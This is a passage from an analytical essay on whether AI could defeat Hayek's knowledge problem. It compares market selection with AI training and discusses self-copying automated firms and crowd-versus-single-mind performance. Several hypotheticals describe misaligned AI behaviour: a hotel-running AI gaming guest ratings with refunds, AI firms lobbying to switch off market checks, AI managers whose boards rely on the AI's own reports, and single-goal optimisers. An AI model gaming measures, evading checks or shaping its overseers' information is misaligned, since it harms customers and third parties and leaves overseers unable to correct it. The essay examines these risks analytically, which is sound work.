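A superintelligence might also find a faster method. Shalizi says known limits rule out any method faster than one whose work grows in direct proportion to *n*. At that rate, a problem that takes one second for 12 million quantities would take about seventeen minutes for 12 billion. No method that fast is known, but AI has recently settled several old questions in mathematics and the theory of computing, so the lack of one in 2012 is weak evidence about what an AI could find.

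Fixed costs, which are common in real production, are a harder problem for planners. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, so a planner can't schedule half a flight. There is no efficient general method for solving problems with many all-or-nothing choices. Fixed costs also cause trouble for markets, because they tend to produce monopolies. A planner doesn't need to find the perfect plan to do better than an imperfect market.

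Shalizi suggests that planners could also save time by splitting the economy into parts and having a separate computer plan each one, much as a firm does. The computers would need a way to coordinate, such as prices, so that they didn't plan to use the same steel. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that traders who deal in pairs can get close to a workable set of prices in a time that grows as the square of the number of goods. A thousandfold increase in goods then means a millionfold increase in work, not 30 billion times as much. The prices they reach depend on who trades with whom first. To save time, even a planner that owned everything might choose to run a market among its own programs.

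### Facts scattered among many people

Even with a fast computer, Shalizi's planner needs to know the stock of every material and what every plant can do, with each good described in enough detail that any two items in a category are interchangeable. *Full Tide of War* describes how much paperwork the American government needed to collect such data for three metals. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about the Soviet attempt, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% building models.

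Hayek thought that some knowledge could never reach a central office as statistics, because officials compile them by lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI removes much of this obstacle. It can read scanned records, watch through cameras, and learn working habits from transcripts of experienced staff. Hayek's shipper knew about half-empty journeys that nobody else had noticed, but a delivery company can now track every lorry. Walmart's headquarters can use till data to work out much of what a shopkeeper once knew about which customers liked peppermint ice cream.

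Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a model of when it pays to move control to the centre. A headquarters deals with *N* local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. If a manager's knowledge can't leave her head, she should own the café as well, because she then gains more from learning what the neighbourhood likes. If it can be written down and passed on, headquarters can coordinate the cafés, but only as many as it has the capacity to follow, which we can call *K*. Let *g* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *a* the share of that value she could produce alone. When the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better if

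*g* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose a hundred cafés have managers who could each produce a fifth of the value alone. If headquarters can follow only ten cafés, coordination must make effort twelve times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If it can follow all hundred, a gain of just over 20% is enough. In the model, AI favours central ownership by making knowledge easier to transfer and by letting one office follow more places.

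Retailers began to centralise decisions long before AI could make them well. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than a hundred employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that these trends are consistent with their argument. Chains have other advantages, such as the power to demand lower prices from suppliers.

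Others think AI leaves Hayek's argument largely intact. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu cites Hayek's remark that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with such knowledge. But Hayek's reason was that statistics lump different things together. A model that reads every delivery note and maintenance log can keep the details separate, so this part of his argument is weaker than it was in 1945. Better sensors and cheaper communication have done more to weaken it than intelligence has. A distant planner couldn't work out by intelligence alone that there is a spare coil of copper under the foreman's bench, but might learn of it from a camera.

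### Knowledge that comes from doing

Some knowledge is hard to record because the person who has it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she experiences these as one impression and couldn't list them.

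Cosmos Institute acknowledges the objection that a machine can learn to do things nobody can explain. Polanyi thought no theory could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. The essay answers that driving is mostly seeing and steering, whereas the manager is interpreting a person within a community she belongs to, with her own reputation at risk. It adds that people chose the machine's training data, and if they recorded the conversation but left out the handshake, the machine can't discover that the handshake mattered.

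The point about missing data is good, though an AI with its own cameras could look for things that nobody had thought to record. The rest of the answer is less convincing. A bank wants to know which borrowers will repay, and it can compare the manager's past predictions with the machine's to see which are more accurate. If the machine's are, the bank has little reason to care that the machine never felt the manager's worry about her reputation.

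In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company started by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, made a similar argument. It had just released its first model, Inkling (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). The company's mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, cites Hayek and Polanyi and says that "Central planning fails not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, and people get it through their work. Cafe Hayek, an economics blog, quoted the passage from a newspaper report and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could.

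Thinking Machines also explains that intelligence is enough by itself in fields such as chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden. A chef or a shopkeeper has several changing goals and knows things that outsiders can't see. Toyota brought skilled craftsmen back to an automated production line in 2014 so that people would keep learning things they could teach the machines. Looking at whether a job has changing goals and hidden knowledge is a sensible way to tell if it will be hard for AI, and it fits a pattern in which AI proves famous theorems before it can run a shop. But the company sells tools for customising models and acknowledges that it profits when customers have their own knowledge to add. Its argument also shows only that an AI has to be in contact with the work, not that a human has to be there too.

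Markets also produce knowledge that nobody had before. Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and in 1979 he launched the Walkman against his colleagues' advice. According to Cosmos Institute, no amount of data about what customers said they wanted would have revealed demand for the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. Lange had noticed that television likewise created the demand for television sets, but he concluded that long-term investment should be left to planners, because present prices couldn't reveal the wants that an investment would create.

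The economist Israel Kirzner illustrates a different gap in knowledge with a story. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles in the kitchen and could have made the toy for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought of using them. Cosmos Institute concludes from this that planners would miss opportunities however much data they had. But noticing what you could do with things you already have is a large part of intelligence, so a superintelligence ought to be much better at it than the mother.

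The Walkman is better evidence against a planner. A more intelligent planner would guess better and need fewer trials, but it would still have to put some products on sale and see what happened. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that no AI could make up for the loss of entrepreneurs when a state abolishes the market. A planner would also be a single judge. If each investor recognises a good but strange idea only one time in ten, an inventor who approaches ten independent investors has a 65% chance of finding a backer. A single planner would have to recognise 65% of such ideas to do as well. A superintelligence might manage that, and might waste less than investors do on bad ideas. If it couldn't recognise that many, it could let many copies of itself make separate bets, but copies tend to share the same blind spots.

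### Reasons to mislead the planner

Linear programming can cope with random errors in its data, but not with people who lie. Shalizi says there is "no good mathematical way" of dealing with this. Soviet managers won bonuses, promotions and moves to Moscow by beating their targets. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of the novel *Red Plenty* points out that a manager judged by the number of items produced does better with ten million defective ones than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review adds that the main problem in the novel was getting materials to the right factories. Maltsev describes an even worse incentive, under which the state set a firm's planned profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10%, a firm that spent 200 roubles on a job earned twice as much as one that spent 100.

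Lange's trial-and-error scheme is open to the same abuse. The board can adjust prices sensibly only if managers order what they need and choose the cheapest methods. Hayek asked why they would do so, and expected the board to need many inspectors, who would have to work out both what a manager did and what he could have done.

An AI could check more claims than human inspectors could, by comparing a factory's reports with its electricity use, deliveries and satellite pictures of its yard. But the managers would have AI too, and could use it to invent consistent records. An AI planner would do better to replace the managers with copies of itself. If the copies shared its goals, they would have no reason to exaggerate how much steel they needed. No human planner has ever had subordinates like that, and developers can't yet guarantee that an AI planner would have them, since they have trouble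 giving even one AI the goals they intend.

Consumers would remain, and they would also have reasons to mislead. If medicine is free and scarce, people exaggerate their symptoms. When they have to pay for it, the price they accept shows something about how much they want it, because they give up something else to buy it, though it also depends on how much money they have. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that a computer can't discover what people would be willing to give up unless people stay involved and tell it their preferences, which is hard in itself. Writers who design planning systems often leave out this step. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* assumes that the authorities already have a list of the goods they want and doesn't explain where it came from. Kantorovich did much the same when he set out to maximise output of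 a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel.

A planner may also do harm even when it has accurate information. Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data and faster computers would have made the seizures more efficient.

### Planning an economy full of AIs

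In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu discussed with Patel whether central planning could work once AI reached human level. With today's computers, a ministry could probably plan the economy of 1920 much better than the planners of the time could. But a planner with advanced AI would have to plan an economy that also contained advanced AI, and AI would probably make that economy more complicated.

If the work of planning grows as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of goods, a computer a thousand times as powerful can plan only about seven times as many goods in the same time. If AI also helped firms develop ten times as many products, the planner would fall behind. In the best case, a better planning method would make the work grow only in proportion to the number of goods, and the planner could keep up with a thousandfold increase in products.

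The planner would also have to predict the other AIs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines may multiply the situations a plan has to allow for, so improvements in planning may also create more to plan for. Suppose a million AI agents buy and sell copper for different owners. Each has private information and plans it can change in a second, and each tries to guess what the rest will do. Those plans are scattered facts of the kind Hayek described, and they go out of date much faster than the plans of human traders. Distance adds to the problem. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so an AI there would have to make many decisions alone.

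How much AI agents would share depends on who owns them. A million agents with one owner could share their records directly, which people can't do, and would have no commercial reason to hide anything from one another. Agents with different owners would hide a good deal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect more centralisation overall if communication keeps getting cheaper and AI keeps improving. They cite studies in which a single AI agent did at least as well as a team of agents. But the tasks in those studies were small, and one agent could see all the relevant information.

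### Outcompeting a market from the inside

Hayek's argument is about replacing the whole market, but an AI doesn't have to do that to become far more powerful than any of its rivals. Walmart plans centrally on a huge scale, and it can do so partly because it buys its goods, lorries and electricity at prices set by other people's trading. An AI company can also use the knowledge in market prices, and add its own advantages, such as better engineering or faster decisions. Hayek's essay therefore gives a powerful AI a good reason to trade. It doesn't give much reason to doubt that one AI could become dominant, though his followers often present it that way.

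Firms already do most of the planning in a market economy. Shalizi cites Herbert Simon's thought experiment in which a Martian looks at Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. The Martian sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations. Shalizi thinks planning works on this limited scale, given good data, and that the scale will grow as computers improve. By Coase's reasoning, AI that makes planning cheaper lets firms grow larger, even if none could ever run the whole economy. Acemoglu worries that the leading AI companies already centralise information, and he wants regulation to keep the economy decentralised.

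A firm that kept growing would eventually weaken the prices it relied on. If it owned every copper mine and every factory that used copper, nobody would trade the metal, and the firm would have to work out its value itself. Mises made this point about a state's coal and iron industries, which could not set a real price for coal while both had the same owner. This gives a very large firm a reason to leave some mines and factories to other owners, or to let its own divisions trade as separate businesses. Either way, it could still control far more than anyone else.

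A superintelligence might not use markets at all. A commenter in *Central planning is intractable*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Shalizi's essay, thought it "phenomenally unlikely" that working through our financial system would be the most powerful thing an AI could do. A superintelligence with better technology might build its own mines and factories and have little need for human suppliers.

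A superintelligence might also have an easier planning problem than any government. Hayek's planner has to serve millions of people, and only they know how much they want each thing. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could ignore those preferences. It would still have to find ore, choose between machines and cope with breakdowns, but it could judge every plan by the number of paperclips it produced. It would not need to plan as well as a market to be dangerous. The Soviet Union allocated steel and labour badly for decades, yet in that time it built one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world.

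## How selection in a market compares with the training of an AI

According to the first welfare theorem, if competitive markets cover everything people care about and settle into equilibrium, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This is a narrower result than maximising a single number, such as wealth or welfare, though people often talk as though markets did that, like an AI that wanted only paperclips.

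To prove this, suppose another outcome would make everybody better off. Nobody could have afforded their part of it, or they would have bought it. Together, those parts would therefore cost more at market prices than everything the economy makes. But profit-seeking firms already maximize the value of their output at those prices, so the economy could not have produced the other outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists the theorem's main conditions: stable preferences, equal access to information, no effects on third parties, and nobody with the power to dictate terms. These conditions never fully hold in practice. Real markets can still move goods to people who want them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how well.

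Even an ideal market has no goal of its own, because the outcome depends on who starts with what. Suppose Ann and Ben like bread and wine equally, prefer to have the same amount of each, and own 12 loaves and 12 bottles between them. If Ann starts with 10 loaves and 2 bottles, she trades four loaves for four bottles, and each of them ends up with six of both. If she starts with 12 loaves and 10 bottles, she trades one loaf for one bottle, which leaves her with 11 of each and Ben with one of each. Both results are Pareto efficient. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that slavery and starvation can be efficient too, if relieving them would make anyone else worse off.

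Under the usual assumptions, a market in equilibrium maximises *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *u*ᵢ measures how well off person *i* is and the weight *a*ᵢ depends on what that person owned at the start. The War Production Board had to choose a weight for tanks and another for farm pumps, whereas in a market the distribution of property sets the weights. Changing who owns what therefore changes the sum that the market maximises.

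The score also leaves out harms that nobody has to pay for. Suppose a copper smelter makes an extra $100,000 a year by dumping waste in a river, which costs the fishing families downstream $300,000. The families could pay the smelter $200,000 to stop, and both sides would gain. But nobody owns the river, so there are no rights to it that the families could buy. Hammond shows that the theorem still holds in principle if polluters pay a price equal to the total damage they do. A government or a court usually has to create that price.

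Unlike a market, an AI is trained on a score that its developer writes down, such as how well it predicts the next word or how many tests its program passes. Training only adjusts the system until it scores well, and many different aims could lead to the same high score, so a developer who knows exactly what the score was may still not know what the finished system will pursue. Similarly, natural selection favored those of our ancestors who left more surviving descendants, yet very few people who understand this try to donate as many eggs or as much sperm as they can.

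### One bit for a billion decisions

Gwern asks readers to imagine running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over several years the owner makes millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, which shop to rent and what to advertise, and then the firm fails. The cause might be an incompetent accountant, a head office in the wrong city, or a war that ruined the suppliers. Whether the firm survived is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, which provides at most one bit of information on average, and the owner has to divide that information among all those decisions. If 5% of firms fail in a typical year, learning whether a particular firm survived provides only 0.29 bits on average, because survival was already likely.

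Gradient training, the standard way to train an AI, gives much finer feedback. After each batch of examples, the computer works out how a small change in every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) would have affected the score *S*. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that helps:

θⱼ ← θⱼ + η ∂*S*/∂θⱼ

Here θⱼ is one parameter and η sets the size of the step. A model with a billion parameters gets a billion separate corrections from each batch.

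Experiments on simple games in the 2010s show how useful such detail can be. In a 2017 experiment that Gwern describes, thousands of slightly different neural networks played an Atari game. The researchers then combined the networks according to their final scores, without working out which differences had helped, which is similar to how bankruptcy selects among firms.

Andrej Karpathy used a slightly less crude method to train a network to play the table-tennis game Pong. The network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each. If it wins 12, training makes all 2,400 decisions in those games more likely and the 17,600 decisions in the lost games less likely, including the good ones. These errors average out over enough games. After three nights on a slow laptop and roughly 200,000 games, the network was slightly better than the computer opponent. Methods like this needed between a third and a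 tenth as many games as the evolutionary one.

PILCO, a program that learned how its surroundings worked and used that knowledge to plan, could balance a pole on a moving cart after about 10 attempts, while methods like Karpathy's could struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needed too much computation to be useful on much harder problems.

Language models now learn from both detailed and sparse feedback. They first read enormous amounts of text, and every token (a word or part of a word) provides feedback. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum information from each token at about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and gets one score at the end of each, often just a pass or a fail. A pass-or-fail score on a 100,000-token attempt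 provides at most one bit, whereas reading the same amount of text could provide up to 1.6 million.

Dwarkesh Podcast explains that the amount a model learns from a given amount of computing is the number of attempts multiplied by the information gained from each, and that both can be low. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred gets only 0.08 bits per attempt on average. According to a June 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle. It probably works partly because the model has already learned a great deal from its training text, so a little feedback can improve it a lot.

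On this measure, the latest stage of AI training looks more like the market than the usual contrast suggests. The big remaining difference is that a model can attempt the same task a thousand times in an afternoon, always from the same starting point, while a retailer can't repeat the 1990s to find out which of its decisions mattered.

### How fast better firms spread

Selection can improve an industry even if no one knows why some firms do better, because those firms grow and the rest shrink. The same rule describes genes and firms. In each round, a gene or firm with a share *p* of the total moves to a share of *p* × *w*/*w̄*, where *w* is its growth factor and *w̄* is the average growth factor.

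Selection on genes is very slow. A gene whose carriers have 3% more children than others takes about 2 ln *N*/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, where *s* is 0.03. In a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations, as Yudkowsky calculated in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). For humans, at 25 years a generation, it would take about 22,000 years. The gene has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all, because most new mutations die out by chance while still rare.

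Suppose a firm has 1% of a market and its sales grow three percentage points a year faster than its rivals'. The ratio of its sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 3% a year. The firm has about 4% of the market after fifty years and reaches half after about 153 (ln 99/0.03). Very few companies survive that long, let alone keep the same advantage.

Selection can work faster in markets than among genes. Yudkowsky notes that a business with an obviously good return can attract investors, while a gene can spread only through its own reproductive success, as if Henry Ford had to sell each car before he could buy the parts for the next 1.01 cars. With enough outside money to grow 30 percentage points faster than its rivals, the same firm would need only 15 years to reach half the market. Rivals can also copy a good idea, which may then spread much faster than the firm that introduced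 it.

Selection works only on differences that last, however. The biologist George Price's equation makes this exact. If *z* is a trait, such as the percentage of orders a firm delivers on time, the change in its average is

Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*),

the covariance between the trait and relative growth. Suppose firms that deliver 90% of orders on time have half the sales in an industry, firms that deliver 80% have the other half, and the punctual ones grow 3% faster. After a year the average rises from 85% to 85.07%. If good staff leave and the punctual firms slip by just 0.15 points in the same year, the gain disappears.

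Firms lose improvements because nobody can copy them accurately, whereas DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and Yudkowsky notes in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that a chief executive can't reproduce by dividing, as a bacterium does. When a large company sets up a new one, the new company may have none of its parent's strengths. Gwern thinks the average firm, leaving aside new technology, is hardly more efficient than it was fifty years ago, and finds the Medici bank's troubles strikingly similar to those of banks today.

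If good firms could clone themselves, one outstanding company's descendants would have taken over every industry by now. Instead, Gwern says, large differences in efficiency between firms persist, which economists have long found paradoxical. The essay gives no figures for these differences. But their persistence is less surprising given that a firm growing three percentage points a year faster than its competitors would take longer than a human lifetime to drive them out.

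A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that imitation should close such gaps sooner. Another reader replied with the example of statistical quality control, which uses measurements from the production line to find out why goods come out faulty. W. Edwards Deming and others urged American manufacturers to use it from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, yet few companies had adopted it even after a national quality award was created in 1987. This is one person's account of an industry he seems to have known well, but it suggests that a firm can hear about a better method for decades without using it.

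Yudkowsky concludes that most of what works in a company comes from human thought. Somebody designs a production system that would take hundreds of bits to describe, and selection through bankruptcy adds only a few more bits by removing some of the bad designs.

### Firms that could copy themselves

If AI systems did all the work in a company, its owner could copy the company exactly. Patel explores this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) soon praised the essay, though Patel says he is only 25% sure that it is roughly right.

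Patel's company would pay once to train an outstanding AI engineer and could then run a million of them. It could copy a whole team that worked well together and put it on a thousand projects. Nobody can make a hundred copies of Elon Musk and give each one $100 million to start a hardware company, but the owner of an equally gifted AI could do just that. Copies of a single chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. (Whether so many copies would cooperate well is a separate question.)

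Copying would remove the two main obstacles to selection among firms. A punctual firm would stay punctual, because its hundredth branch would run on the same software as its first. It could also grow without having to hire and train people. If a firm's sales doubled every year relative to its rivals' sales, it would go from 1% of the market to half in under seven years instead of 153. Gwern likewise expects that companies made of software could start to evolve large gains in efficiency, "rapidly exceeding all progress to date".

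Several readers of the essay doubted this. One estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States at the time could run tens of millions of agents, far too few for the companies Patel describes. If computing is scarce, a firm with a fixed budget might do better with one agent than with two that have to split the budget and keep each other informed. Another participant in the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion expected billions of agents eventually. A third thought that anyone who found a good way to run an automated business would soon lose the advantage to imitators, because AI would copy the business model as easily as it copied the staff. The limit on computing will probably ease as developers build more data centres. Easy imitation is a more lasting problem for the firm, though it helps good methods spread.

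Exact copying also has a drawback. If every firm is identical, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, so selection has no effect. Yudkowsky made a similar point about tiny self-copying machines. If their makers encrypt the instructions so that any error ruins the instructions, the machines can multiply for thousands of generations without evolving. An automated economy would improve by selection only if somebody kept trying different versions. A commenter on Patel's essay added that an error in one copy would appear everywhere almost at once, whereas a slower human system is harder to break.

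A company that can copy any worker also has less reason to buy from other companies. Coase's reasoning implies that it should grow. Patel asks whether the first firm to automate everything would absorb the whole economy. He thinks this isn't inevitable, because a firm's internal plans still need an outside check.

### A test that is hard to fool

Patel takes that idea from Gwern, who describes many successful systems as two learners, one inside the other. The inner learner is fast but may optimize for the wrong thing, while the outer one is slow and wasteful but selects by results.

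DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this arrangement to train teams of agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. The aim was to win matches, but a win or a loss gives very little information about thousands of moves. So each agent learned from points it earned during the match, such as for taking a flag. An agent trained only to earn points might score highly while its team lost, so after each set of matches the researchers replaced the weaker of 30 agents with altered copies of the stronger ones, judging strength by matches won. The alterations included changes to how much each kind of point counted. This removed agents with misleading rewards, while the survivors could still learn quickly within each game.

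People fit the same pattern, because natural selection acts about once a generation while the brain learns all the time. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope assumes two updates a second and a generation of twenty years, so a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection acts once.

In a market economy, firms adapt faster than bankruptcy weeds them out. Their managers look at weekly sales, complaints or the number of daily users, and change course. These measures are useful because they arrive quickly, but a company can improve them in ways that do it no good, for instance by giving the product away. To survive, it eventually has to earn more than it spends, whatever its managers chose to measure.

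This is the strongest argument for keeping markets around AI, and it applies even if AI plans far better than any market. The faster an AI learns to maximise the wrong measure, the sooner it does damage. For example, an AI that runs a chain of hotels and learns to maximise guest ratings might discover within days that giving refunds leads to five-star reviews. Ratings would stay excellent while the refunds drove the chain into insolvency, which would at least stop the AI.

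Gwern compares bankruptcy to pain. People who can't feel pain because of leprosy or nerve damage often injure themselves, so researchers spent years developing gloves and socks that gave a warning when heat or pressure became dangerous. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on. Pain works better because people can't choose to turn it off.

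Profit is a much less complete test than pain, though. It shows whether customers will pay more for something than it costs the firm to make, but a smelter can easily make a profit while poisoning a river. If an AI found thousands of such ways to push its costs onto other people, competition would help it grow. Selection by profit can correct an AI that wastes its owner's money, but it can't be relied on to correct one that makes money by harming people who have no say in the sale.

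### Surviving without passing the test

A rich firm also takes a long time to go bankrupt. Gwern gives the example of Sears, the American retailer, and allows that such a company may take decades to fail. Suppose a firm has $100 billion in savings that earn 5% a year. If its business loses $5 billion a year, the interest covers the loss, so the firm could carry on indefinitely while being wrong about nearly everything its customers want.

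Market selection could take decades and still be tolerable when companies changed only as fast as their staff could work. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as people would make a century's worth of decisions in a year, possibly before its first audit. Some of those decisions might be irreversible, and an economy can learn from a company's failure only if there are people left to do the learning.

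Shareholders can step in earlier by replacing the managers. But Patel expects full automation to make this harder, because the AI managers would have all the information about the business and the shareholders would have roughly as little as they do now. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the next fifteen years, describes companies with a human board of directors and effectively no human managers. Such a board could still dismiss its AI, but it would be judging the AI mostly from reports the AI had written.

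A powerful firm may also be able to switch the test off, as the patients did with their gloves. It can win a subsidy, a rescue or a licence that keeps competitors out. Gwern calls the market's test "uncheatable" but also says that large corporations often survive through monopoly or by influencing their regulators, which amounts to cheating it. The less bankruptcy depends on what customers want, the weaker the selection for serving them. An AI that was very good at law and persuasion could probably get favourable rules more cheaply than today's lobbyists can, and some firms would earn a higher return from that than from improving their products.

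Gwern argues that companies can and should rely less on this outer test as their planning improves, but should never give it up entirely while their internal aims differ from what the test rewards. This is sound advice for an economy with many firms, where selection corrects mistakes by letting other firms replace those that made them. If one AI-run firm had already bought or displaced all the others, it could keep failing until its resources ran out, with no rival to replace it.

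## Whether many minds can match one larger or faster mind

Patel's automated firm could run a million copies of its best engineer. The gain would depend on how well a million minds can work together, and people who debate this often cite a game of chess.

### Kasparov against fifty thousand people

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four chess stars aged between 14 and 19 recommended replies to his moves, and the players debated them on a public forum before choosing by vote, typically with about 5,000 votes per move. Each round took two days.

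Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet team that also chose its moves by vote. The World Team played much better. On move 10 it made a queen move that nobody had tried in that position in any recorded game, and soon many commentators thought it was at least level. The idea came from Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion. She kept track of the lines of play the forum had analysed and what was wrong with them, so members repeated less of one another's work. Strong grandmasters began sending her their ideas. From move 10 to move 50, voters chose the move she recommended every time, even when the other three advisers all disagreed with her.

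Computers later showed that after move 50 the game would have been a draw if both sides had played correctly. On move 54 Krush recommended giving up a pawn. The voters agreed, and the move lost them the game, though another adviser had suggested one that would have saved it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky concluded that human minds combine badly. The World Team played far better against Garry Kasparov than its best members could have played alone. But it still lost, even though by Yudkowsky's rough count its voters had about 10¹⁸ synapses, the connections between brain cells, and Kasparov had about 10¹⁴. The parts of one brain exchange information very quickly, whereas the voters had to put everything into words. A team of AIs might share a whole analysis instead of describing it.

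Yudkowsky later added a correction noting that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thinking. He accepts that this weakens the evidence substantially. Kasparov also had two advisers. With those advantages he only just beat a crowd of mostly ordinary players, so the game is weak evidence of how many people it takes to equal one champion. It is better evidence of how much organisation matters, because the crowd became strong when one person began keeping track of its ideas, and it later followed her into a mistake.

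Voting alone works only on questions that most voters get right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Most voters will usually miss a hard chess move, so a group needs some way for the few who see it to convince the rest.

Many minds can match one larger or faster mind when a right answer is easy to demonstrate. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, asked people to work out which letter stood for which digit by proposing sums and seeing the results. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

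### Steps that have to wait

Even a group that cooperates perfectly can't do everything at once. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out the limit in the 1960s. If a fraction *f* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest equally, they finish it

*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*)

times as fast as one worker would. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the last. A thousand workers can get through the other 90 hours of work in about five minutes, but the whole job still takes them 10.09 hours, so they are 9.9 times as fast. A million workers would barely improve on that. One worker who is ten times as fast finishes in ten hours, and has nobody to coordinate with. Jones's weak links obey the same arithmetic.

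A single fast worker can complete more steps in sequence than many slower ones, an advantage Yudkowsky calls greater "serial causal depth". Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the first engine, and chip companies don't get new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10¹² remarks long. An ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out 10¹⁴ operations in sequence in a day. Each operation is far simpler than a remark, but the comparison suggests why a fast machine might do in a week what takes a large institution decades.

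Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* pointed out that people often add computers to do more work, which scales much better than doing the same work sooner. In the example, the thousand workers could spend ten hours on the sequential steps and the next 90 on work that can be divided, completing 90,000 hours of it in the time one person needs for 90. Search engines grow this way. Another commenter replied that many problems don't divide so neatly, and that signals between distant machines can't travel faster than light, which already matters to high-speed traders.

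A large population of minds has its greatest advantage when people need many separate answers, such as a diagnosis for every patient. A faster mind helps far more than extra minds when a problem requires a long chain of reasoning to reach a single answer.

### What happens when science adds scientists

Yudkowsky thinks human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade helps more than extra people. This is his impression as an outsider, but economists have measured something similar. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If each researcher had remained as productive as before, that many would have doubled the density about every six weeks. They also calculated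 that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Crowding could produce a similar pattern, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same attention. Economists often represent crowding by making progress proportional to *N* to the power λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The same number of researchers thinking a hundred times as fast would make progress a hundred times as fast, provided their experiments sped up equally.

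There is some evidence that large scientific fields become crowded. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes very many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited. New work then has trouble getting noticed, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes.

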